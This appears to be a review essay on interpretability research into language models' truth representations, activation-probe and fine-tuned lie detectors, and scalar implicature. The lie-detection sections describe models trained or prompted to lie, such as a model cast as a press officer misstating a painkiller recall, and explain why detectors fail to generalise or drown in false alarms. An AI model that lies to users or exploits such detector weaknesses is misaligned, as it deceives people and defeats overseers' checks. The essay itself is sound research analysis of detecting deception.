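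Marks and Tegmark's own experiments use simple sentences such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada," rather than lies. To find where the model represents whether a sentence is true, they gave Llama-2-13B two labeled examples, then this sentence and the words "This statement is:". They replaced single activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true. This affected the answer in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the sentence including the full stop, and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably represent the city and those at the end of the prompt contain the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the end of the sentence.

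Researchers found directions in language models' activations that separate true sentences from false ones. Probes trained on one set of sentences also worked on others, such as sentences on a different topic. Intervening along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions computed as differences of means generalised about as well as ordinary probe weights and had more influence on the models' answers. Kwon found the opposite when comparing the two kinds of direction, so neither is the better choice in general.

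### Truth, or something that goes with it

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a probe with high accuracy may be tracking something that only correlates with truth. In earlier work, they had noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data included claims such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It stayed low even for probes trained on some other negated sentences.

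Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature that could cause this kind of failure, which they call close association. "Beijing" and "China" go together, and they still do in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Suppose a model represents truth and association as two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. Then a true plain sentence has the activation $(1, 1)$ and a false one $(-1, -1)$, while a true negated sentence has $(1, -1)$ and a false one $(-1, 1)$. A probe trained on plain sentences could have the weights $(1, 1)$. Its score for a true negated sentence is

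$$(1,1)\cdot(1,-1) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

and it is also 0 for a false one, so the probe can only guess.

If the model represents association twice as strongly as truth, the probe's weights for truth and association are $(1, 2)$. A true negated sentence has the activation $(1, -2)$, so its score is $1 - 4 = -3$, and the probe gets every negated sentence wrong. If the model instead represents truth twice as strongly as association, the score is $+3$ and the probe is right. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences removes association from the difference of means, leaving only truth.

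Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in Llama-2-13B. The truth directions for plain and negated sentences about cities were opposite in early layers, then roughly at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers. Sentences with "larger than" and "smaller than" had opposite truth directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

A probe could also be detecting whether text is probable rather than whether it is true. For plain sentences about cities, the probability that Llama-2-70B gave the text had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For negated sentences the correlation was −0.63, because the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both kinds of sentence therefore can't be relying on probability alone.

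Negations remove one confound, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that others are harder to remove. Researchers can only train probes on claims whose truth is settled, and such claims are also easy to verify online and widely believed. A probe for "most Westerners believe this" might score as well as a probe for truth. The two probes would give different results on disputed questions, where a lie detector would be most useful but researchers have no labels to check it against.

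### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating a representation as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough by itself.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The criterion doesn't apply to claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because nobody can label them true or false without dispute.

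Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be consistent with one another. A model that represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "The cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. The probes that failed on negated sentences did not meet this criterion.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. If one direction separates true from false claims about cities, it should also do so for claims about numbers or plants. Without uniformity, researchers couldn't trust a probe on a subject for which they have no labels.

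To use the representation, a model must rely on it when producing text. For example, a model might answer that umbrellas keep people dry. If it uses its representation of whether that claim is true, its answers about umbrellas should get worse when researchers shift its activation for the claim towards falsity.

It is hard to test whether a model uses its beliefs when it may be lying because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. Suppose a model believes it is raining but has instructions to lie about the weather, so it answers "sunny". If researchers steer its belief to "sunny", it should answer "raining". If steering along a direction makes the model answer "sunny" whatever its instructions, that direction probably controls the wording of the answer and not the belief.

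Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across topics, which supports uniformity, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard consider the results, especially those from single heads, compatible with some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism (functionalist accounts roughly identify a belief by what it does in a system).

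Moderate coherence is a bigger problem for lie detection than for the claim that models have something like beliefs. People's beliefs aren't fully coherent either, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. But to call the chatbot's answer about the kettle a lie, researchers must show that it contradicts the chatbot's belief. If a probe marks both "There is a recall" and "There is no recall" as true, researchers can't use it to tell whether the chatbot lied.

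The text before a statement also affects a truth probe's output. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examined where in a model the output depends on related earlier sentences. Some dependence is reasonable, since "The streets are wet" is more likely to be true after "It has been pouring all morning". But if the earlier sentence is a character's lie or a line in a play, the probe's output may reflect what would be true if that sentence were true, rather than what the model represents as true of the world.

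### Catching models that lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that lies and evidence that it has learned the correct answers. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes training models on dialogues in which "Assistant 1" always tells the truth and "Assistant 2" always lies. As Assistant 2, the models also lied reliably about questions that weren't in the training dialogues, so training probably hadn't just replaced the facts they had learned with falsehoods. It is less clear whether the model or the character is lying, since the model may represent Assistant 2 as a dishonest character and write what such a character would say.

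Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, measured a model's belief by asking it a question in a neutral way and recording the answer. They then asked the question again in a situation that put pressure on the model. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 judged whether it was a lie. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings.

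In one example, the model plays a press officer for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. The manager wants to focus on a packaging defect. When a customer asks about the recall, the model says that a packaging defect caused it, and this answer is labeled "lie". Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent itself as playing someone who would say this, or may hold different beliefs while playing the part.

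The labels have other problems. Hopkins and colleagues write that a lie must be false and that the model must know it is. But the instructions for GPT-5 also list omissions and "technically true but misleading information" as lies, and tell it not to infer intent. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels. On samples of ten or fewer examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with one of the researchers 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the category.

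The detectors were Google's Gemma-3 models, fine-tuned to answer whether the transcript contained a lie. Hopkins and colleagues report the detectors' AUROC, the probability that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but on new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting without any training. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned surface features of the settings instead of a general concept of deceit.

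Noisy labels could explain part of the drop if GPT-5 made different mistakes in different settings, but they can't explain all of it, because the detectors did well on the kinds of lie they had trained on. The result also fits an earlier one: Hopkins and colleagues report that detectors tested on the benchmark Liars' Bench failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, 19 teams competed in July 2026 to build better detectors, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

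The Gemma detectors gave their verdicts as text, so their failure doesn't show that activation probes fail too. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, and another model that read its written reasoning. They first checked existing models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found that many didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. A detector may find nothing in such a model because the model isn't lying.

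Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models and used their written reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs. They also tested 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that lied only because a prompt led them to. On these prompted lies, all four detectors worked better in more capable models. On the 13 models with trained-in lies, both activation probes and the word-probability classifier did much worse.

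The detector that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest statements it didn't flag. But Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, so the test favoured this detector. They conclude that current detectors can't support highly confident claims about what a model believes.

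### When lies are rare

A detector's test score can also give the wrong impression of how useful it would be in practice. Hopkins and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the statements were lies. Suppose instead that only 1 statement in 1,000 is a lie, and that a probe catches 95% of lies and raises a false alarm for 1% of honest statements. These figures are invented and flatter current detectors. Out of 100,000 statements, 100 are lies and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest statements. The share of its alarms that are right is

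$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%,$$

or about 9%. With equal numbers of lies and honest statements, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right.

If 1 statement in 1,000 is a lie, the probe would need a false-alarm rate just under 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. An AUROC doesn't show whether a detector achieves this, because it averages over all alarm thresholds. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 that caught 82% of lies and wrongly flagged 18% of honest statements would do far worse. Among 100,000 statements, it would catch 82 lies and raise nearly 18,000 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 220 would be right.

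Checking each flagged statement with a second detector could help a lot. If the second detector were as good as the probe and its errors were unrelated, about 90% of the statements that both flagged would be lies. But two detectors that rely on the same surface features will tend to make the same mistakes. Lies are also much more common in some situations than in others. Four of the models that Hopkins and colleagues put under pressure lied in 20% to 42% of their answers, and at those rates most of the statements the probe flagged would be lies.

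### One direction for both?

If a model interprets remarks by comparing a speaker's words with the speaker's beliefs, it might make the same comparison for its own statements. The "assistant" in a chat is in some ways another character whose lines the model writes, as Assistant 2 was. One direction in the model's activations could then represent that a speaker doesn't believe what they are saying, whether the speaker is Noor or the model.

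The results on frames complicate this. Steele and colleagues found separate routers for what Anna believes and for what is real. If a model treats its own beliefs as reality, its own lie conflicts with the reality frame, while Noor's lie conflicts with the belief frame. The model could still use the same comparison for both lies, but it would get the two beliefs by different routes.

Indirect evidence suggests that the model's role as speaker makes a difference. Hopkins and colleagues found that models recognised lies better when asked about "the assistant" in a transcript than when asked "Did you lie?" They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked about itself. The prompts differed in other ways too. The simplest first-person prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, while the third-person prompt required an explanation and a score from 1 to 100. The comparison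 also covers only the models' answers, which could differ even if the same direction represented both kinds of lie.

A direct test would be to train a probe on the model's own lies and honest statements, then apply it while the model reads what Noor says about the almond milk in her pitcher. The test needs all four combinations of what she saw and what she says, because a probe that detects false sentences and one that detects a speaker's disbelief would give the same result on two of them.

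| What Noor saw and says | True? | Does she believe it? | Probe for false sentences | Probe for a speaker's disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the swap, says "almond" | Yes | Yes | No alarm | No alarm |
| Saw the swap, says "oat" | No | No | Alarm | Alarm |
| Missed the swap, says "oat" | No | Yes | Alarm | No alarm |
| Missed the swap, says "almond" | Yes | No | No alarm | Alarm |

The bottom row is a lie that happens to be true, like the prisoner's in Sartre's story. The model's own statements rarely resemble the bottom two rows. If researchers choose questions that the model can answer correctly, its lies are always false and its honest statements are always true. A probe trained on these statements could be detecting either falsity or the speaker's disbelief, and researchers can tell which only by testing it on a speaker whose beliefs differ from the model's.

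Researchers should also train a probe on Noor's statements and test it on the model's own, since a probe trained on the model's statements could succeed on Noor's by using a cue that both sets share, such as a motive for lying. If both probes worked on all the combinations, researchers could steer the model by adding the shared direction while it reads the third row, where Noor makes an honest mistake, and then ask it whether she is lying and whether she saw the swap. If the model called her a liar but still answered that she had missed the swap, the direction would affect its verdict without changing the belief it attributes to her. If it answered that she had seen the swap, the steering would have changed the attributed belief as well, which could explain the new verdict.

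## Implicature: what the speaker knows and leaves unsaid

A speaker who implicates something usually believes what she says. To work out what she left unsaid, a hearer has to consider what else she could have said and whether she knew enough to say it.

### From "some" to "not all"

Suppose there are three umbrellas in the office stand. Ada opens each of them and tells Ben, "Some of the umbrellas are broken." Ben concludes that at least one of them works. Her sentence doesn't say this, because "some" is literally true even if all three are broken, and she could add "in fact, all of them" without contradicting herself. Linguists call Ben's conclusion a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" belong to a scale of weaker and stronger words. He can reach it in five steps:

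1. Ada said that some of the umbrellas are broken.
2. She could have said "all", which is just as short and would have told him more.
3. If she had known that all of them were broken, she would have said so. So she doesn't know that all of them are broken.
4. She has opened every umbrella, so she knows whether all of them are broken.
5. So she knows that not all of them are broken.

If $K$ stands for "Ada knows that", the last three steps are

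$$\neg K(\text{all}), \qquad K(\text{all}) \lor K(\text{not all}), \qquad \text{therefore } K(\text{not all}).$$

Only step 4 depends on how much Ada knows. If she had opened only two umbrellas and found both broken, she would still have said "some", but Ben could not have gone past step 3.

A hearer could skip the five steps by learning that "some" usually means "not all". This rule gives the same answer as the steps whenever the speaker is fully informed, so we can tell which one a hearer uses only when the speaker has seen just part of the evidence.

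### Laura's letters

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested this on people. They first extended the Rational Speech Act model to speakers who don't know everything. If $o$ is what the speaker has observed, she chooses an utterance $u$ by averaging over the states $m$ that she still considers possible:

$$P_S(u \mid o) \propto \exp\left(\alpha \sum_m P(m \mid o)\,\ln P_{\text{lit}}(m \mid u)\right).$$

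An utterance that is false in any of these states gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A speaker who has opened two umbrellas therefore can't say "all", since the third may work.

For example, suppose Ada has opened all three umbrellas and can say that none, some or all of them are broken. Suppose also that $\alpha = 1$ and that, before she speaks, Ben considers every number of broken umbrellas equally likely. If all three are broken, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" a weight of 1/3, so she says "some" a quarter of the time. If one or two are broken, she always says "some". After hearing "some", Ben gives "all three are broken" a probability of $0.25/(1+1+0.25)$, or 11%.

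If she has opened only two, she says "some" whenever two or three are broken. If only one is broken, she says "some" two times out of three, because the broken one may be the one she didn't open. The probability that all three are broken is now $1/(1+1+\tfrac{2}{3})$, or 37.5%, so the implicature disappears.

In the first experiment, 50 people read short scenarios about three objects. In one scenario, letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and three letters have arrived. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three of them, depending on the version, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks, before and after her remark. They also bet on whether she knew the exact number.

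When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, the difference between the two bets was not significant. Bets on three checks were significantly lower when she had looked at all three letters than when she had looked at one or at two, and this comparison tests more directly whether her knowledge matters.

These results exclude 45 of the 150 trials because participants weren't confident enough that Laura knew the number after looking at all the letters, or that she didn't know it after looking at only some. On average, participants bet $27 that she knew it after looking at one letter and $35 after two. The exclusion is reasonable, since the theory is about what the hearer thinks the speaker knows. The model also fitted well (a correlation of 0.95) when Goodman and Stuhlmüller used all the trials and each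 participant's own bets about Laura's knowledge.

A second experiment with another 50 people replaced "some" with a number. If Laura has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a check inside, the letter she hasn't opened could contain another, so there could be two checks in total but not three. People bet accordingly, putting significantly more on one check than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. A simple rule that partial knowledge cancels the implicature would not predict this.

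The design is useful for research on language models because Laura's remark about the checks stays the same while her knowledge changes. A model that has only learned that "some" means "not all" should draw the same conclusion however much she knows.

### Steering towards "not all"

The inference is much stronger for some words than for others, which linguists call scalar diversity. People readily infer "not all" from "some" but less often infer "not hot" from "warm". This may be partly because some stronger words come to mind more readily than others. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) describes earlier work that used GPT-2 to estimate how surprising the stronger word would be in place of the weaker one. The estimates correlated with scalar diversity, so even an old model's predictions contain information relevant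 to step 2.

In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (April 2026), Cho looked for scalar diversity in the activations of versions of LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma2 and OLMo. The study used 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words from experiments with people. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote sets of three sentences, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "All" or "Not all" in place of "Some".

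Cho represented each sentence by concatenating its activations from several layers. Cho then estimated a steering vector by subtracting the "all" representation from the "not all" representation, using three sets of sentences per word pair. After adding a multiple of this vector to the representation of the "some" sentence, Cho counted the interpretation as pragmatic if the result had a higher cosine similarity to the "not all" sentence than to the "all" sentence.

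Without steering, pragmatic interpretations were rare. Cho then compared uniform steering, which used the same strength for every word pair, with graded steering, which varied the strength across five grades of pairs. The grades were based on how strongly people draw the implicature, and steering was strongest for grade A and weakest for grade E. The table shows how much the share of pragmatic interpretations rose, in percentage points.

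| Grade | Example | Uniform steering, range over the four models | Graded, LLaMA3 | Graded, Qwen2 | Graded, Gemma2 | Graded, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | some, all | 83–93 | 83 | 93 | 87 | 88 |
| B | warm, hot | 91–94 | 79 | 84 | 70 | 92 |
| C | good, excellent | 80–92 | 30 | 45 | 22 | 69 |
| D | tired, exhausted | 88–97 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| E | pretty, beautiful | 92–98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

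Cho concludes that the models' representations encode graded sensitivity to scalar words, and that graded steering recovers it. But the grades determined the steering strength, so grade E would be expected to show a weaker effect simply because it was steered less. With equal steering, grade E shifted at least as much as grade A. Assigning the grades to the word pairs at random would show how much of the pattern comes from the steering strengths alone. The grades are also questionable, since Cho cites "warm" as a word that rarely implies "not hot" but puts it in the second-strongest grade.

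One result depends less on the design. Word pairs that scored higher under graded steering also tended to score higher without steering (correlations of 0.27 to 0.39), while uniform steering erased this order. Some of the order may therefore come from the models. But pairs that start out closer to the "not all" sentence will also cross over first under weak steering, whether or not people draw strong implicatures from them.

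The success of uniform steering is weak evidence, because the measure nearly guarantees it. Suppose the "not all" sentence has the representation $(3,1)$, the "all" sentence $(1,3)$ and the "some" sentence $(1,2)$. The first two vectors have the same length, so dot products are enough to compare the cosines. The "some" sentence has a dot product of 5 with "not all" and 7 with "all". Subtracting "all" from "not all" gives $(2,-2)$, and adding half of this to the "some" sentence moves it to $(2,1)$, where the dot products are 7 and 5. Adding a large enough multiple of the difference between two sentences always moves a representation closer to the one it is pushed towards than to the other.

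The vector probably doesn't represent the speaker's knowledge either. The sentences about pets have no character who says them or has seen only some of the pets, so the "all" and "not all" versions don't differ in what a speaker knows. The "not all" versions add the conclusion of the inference, but they also add the word "not", which is a simpler explanation of what the vector represents. Sentences such as "Only some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" would help separate the two explanations, because they express the stronger reading without "not".

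Cho also never put the steered representations back into the models, so the experiment can't show that the direction affects how a model answers a question about the pets, let alone that the answer depends on what somebody knows.

### Taking an implicature back

Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a remark, so another test of understanding is whether a model then changes its conclusion. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures, each with a remark that cancels it. In one, Bo offers to help and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then cancels this suggestion by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now.

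The study treats cancellation as a change in belief. If $b$ is the implied belief, $u$ the first remark and $u^{\times}$ the cancelling one, a model recognises the implicature if it finds $b$ more probable than its negation after $u$. It recognises the cancellation if

$$P(b \mid u, u^{\times}) < P(b \mid u).$$

A correct belief update requires both. Ninety people rated how likely the implied beliefs were, with or without the cancelling remark. In the table, the first figure is the share of implicatures recognised and the second is the share of correct belief updates. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

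| Source of the implicature | People | Qwen 3 32B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" in phone conversations | 100%, 100% | 94%, 91% | 83%, 80% |
| Newspaper articles | 90%, 90% | 90%, 84% | 84%, 81% |
| Short exchanges written for research | 91%, 90% | 77%, 76% | 81%, 76% |
| Other implicatures in phone conversations | 78%, 72% | 42%, 40% | 44%, 34% |

The models came close to people on newspaper articles but did much worse on ordinary conversation. Some of these figures are distorted, though, because the implied belief is always the right answer on the recognition test. A tendency to answer "true" therefore raises a model's score, and a tendency to answer "false" lowers it. The smallest Qwen 3 model, without written reasoning, recognised 0% of the implicatures in all four rows, which must result from such a tendency. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 78% on the conversations in the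 bottom row, as high as people and well above the 32-billion version, but it probably doesn't understand conversation better than the larger model does.

The cancellation scores also disadvantage the GPT models. The researchers could read exact probabilities for Qwen, so even a tiny drop counted as a success, but they estimated each GPT probability from ten answers. If GPT-5.4 rejected the implied belief in all ten answers before the cancelling remark, the estimated probability was already zero and couldn't fall, so the item counted as a failure.

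The scores for "some" have a different problem. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the remark and asked the models whether the implied belief was true based on what they already knew, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still gave the expected answer for every item about "some". One such belief is that some, but not all, places tax people heavily, which anyone would accept without hearing a speaker say "some". A perfect score on these items is therefore not evidence that a model inferred anything from the speaker's choice of words.

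Written reasoning often made models worse at this implicature. Among the eight models tested with and without it, the recognition score for "some" fell in six, rose in one and stayed the same in one. For Qwen 3 14B, it fell from 89% to 59%. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), thinking also makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. A model that reasons at length may fall back on the logic-textbook definition of "some" as "at least one", which is correct but isn't what people usually mean.

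A model can recognize that an implicature has been cancelled without considering what the speaker knows. In the item about taxes, the speaker adds, "I think they all do that now." This states the stronger alternative, so the model can revise its answer from the new words alone. If the speaker instead added that she had only checked two places, the model would learn nothing new about the others and would have to work out that she didn't know enough to say "all".

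### Probabilities and answers

Researchers can test whether a model draws an implicature by asking it a question or by measuring the probability it assigns to a sentence that states the implicature. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, May 2026) compared the two methods on 60 pairs of scalar words, with 100 sentences for each pair. The six models were small versions of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, with at most 7 billion parameters.

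For the direct measure, Cho took a sentence such as "The movie is good" and compared the probabilities of two continuations, "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". For the other measure, the model had to either say whether it could conclude the first continuation from "The movie is good" or choose between the two continuations.

The two methods agreed poorly, with most correlations between 0.10 and 0.25 and some slightly negative. The models usually seemed much better at implicature when they answered questions. When Qwen2 had to choose between the two sentences, it often scored close to 100%, but in most of these conditions it scored equally well on every scalar word, including those from which people rarely draw an implicature. The sentence that expressed the implicature was always option 1, so Qwen2 may have been choosing the first option regardless of its content.

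The direct measure has its own problems, because the probability of a sentence depends on more than whether it follows from the previous one. Suppose that after "The movie is good. The movie is", a model gives "excellent" a probability of 2% and "not" a probability of 5%, and after "not" it gives "excellent" a probability of 10%. The probability of "not excellent" is then $0.05 \times 0.10$, or 0.5%, so the direct measure favours "excellent" by four to one. Yet the same model, if asked, might correctly answer that the speaker doesn't think the movie is excellent. Speakers leave implicatures unsaid, so text in which they go on to state them may be rare.

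Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows about a language, from performance, how they use it in a particular situation. In earlier work on other language tasks, Hu and Levy (2023) argued that a model's probabilities are closer to its competence and its answers are closer to its performance. Cho finds that neither measure reliably establishes competence at implicature. A low probability may mean only that the sentence is unusual, and a high score may come from a tendency to choose option 1, so either result alone supports only a claim about that test.

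A better test would apply the same measure to the same sentence in two situations:

$$\log P(\text{"not all"} \mid \text{speaker saw everything}) - \log P(\text{"not all"} \mid \text{speaker saw part}).$$

Sentence length and the model's habits should affect both terms about equally, so their effects would mostly cancel out. If the model takes the speaker's knowledge into account, the difference should be positive. Researchers could calculate the same difference for answers to a question. If the two results agreed, that would be much stronger evidence of competence than a high score on either.

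### When the skill appears in training

In an early study, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis and colleagues (2023) concluded that a model's ability to understand implicature depends on how developers fine-tune it. They had models decide whether an indirect reply meant yes or no, as when Ben asks Ada if she is coming for a walk and she says that it's pouring. Only models fine-tuned with instructions written for individual examples did significantly better than guessing. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training, got 57.7% right.

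Newer models do better before any fine-tuning. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained only to predict text. OLMo-2 models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%. This fits Kwon's finding that, in models without chat training, a probe can recover what a sender wants.

Yu and colleagues also used a new task to follow six models through two later stages of training. Each item gives two possible replies to a remark. For example, a man asked whether he is going to the gym might say that he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, or he might ask whether he ever does anything else on a Friday. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why he might prefer it to the other. This is close to step 2 of the derivation because the model must consider what else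 the speaker could have said.

GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of 10 by comparing them with reference explanations that GPT-4o had written and three of the researchers had approved. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 before fine-tuning. After training on example answers and then on preferences between answers, models generally scored 8 or higher, and they beat their untuned versions in 80% to 90% of head-to-head comparisons. Training on example answers alone helped less consistently, and the untuned OLMo-2-32B beat the version trained this way in 57% of comparisons.

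The head-to-head results don't distinguish understanding a speaker from explaining things well, and explaining well is much of what fine-tuning teaches. The scores on yes-or-no questions are better evidence that some of the skill comes from predicting text, because those questions require no explanation. Neither task varies what the speaker knows.

### The missing link

According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), the pragmatic skills that emerge in language models are mainly those that researchers don't think require inferences about mental states. A hearer needs such an inference to work out an implicature from "some" through the five-step derivation, but not to reach it by a rule, so this implicature could show where the boundary lies between skills that require these inferences and skills that don't.

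To show that a model uses the speaker's knowledge, a study would have to vary that knowledge, read it from the activations and show that the implicature changes when the activations do. None of the studies discussed here does all three, though one that does may exist. Goodman and Stuhlmüller varied the speaker's knowledge but studied people. Trott used their experiment to test GPT-3 in *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?*, but tested the model's answers, not its activations. Cho and Maeng (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?*, studied whether phrases such as "at least" suggest that a speaker lacks exact information, but they varied whether the context was precise or approximate rather than what the speaker knew. Cho's steering study changed activations but had no speaker whose knowledge could vary.

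The smallest useful experiment needs only two stories. In the first, Ada opens all three umbrellas and Dan opens two of them at another time, and they don't discuss what they found. In the second, Ada opens two and Dan opens all three. Both stories end with Ada telling Ben, "Some of the umbrellas are broken," and both contain the same words, so a classifier that counts words can't distinguish them. The model has to estimate how likely it is that all three are broken, and answer whether Ada knows how many are. Its estimate should be higher for the second story. If it isn't, but the model also answers that Ada knows the number in both stories, it may have misjudged her knowledge rather than ignored it, just as some of Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants may have misjudged Laura's.

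Researchers would next train a probe to detect whether a person has complete information, using stories about other people and objects in which nobody says "some". They would apply the probe just before Ada speaks. If it distinguishes the two stories, they could copy the part of the activation that carries Ada's knowledge from the first story into the second. If the model uses her knowledge, its answers should now indicate that she knows how many umbrellas are broken, and it should assign a lower probability to all three being broken. Its answers should still indicate that she opened two. Cho's "not all" vector, if it works inside a running model, might change the answer about the umbrellas but should not change the answer about Ada's knowledge.

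The swap could still have introduced a general preference for "not all" along with Ada's knowledge. Another story, in which Ada and Dan both open only two umbrellas, would test this. If the swap changes only what Ada knows, giving her complete knowledge should make "all three" less likely when she says "some" but have no effect when Dan says it.
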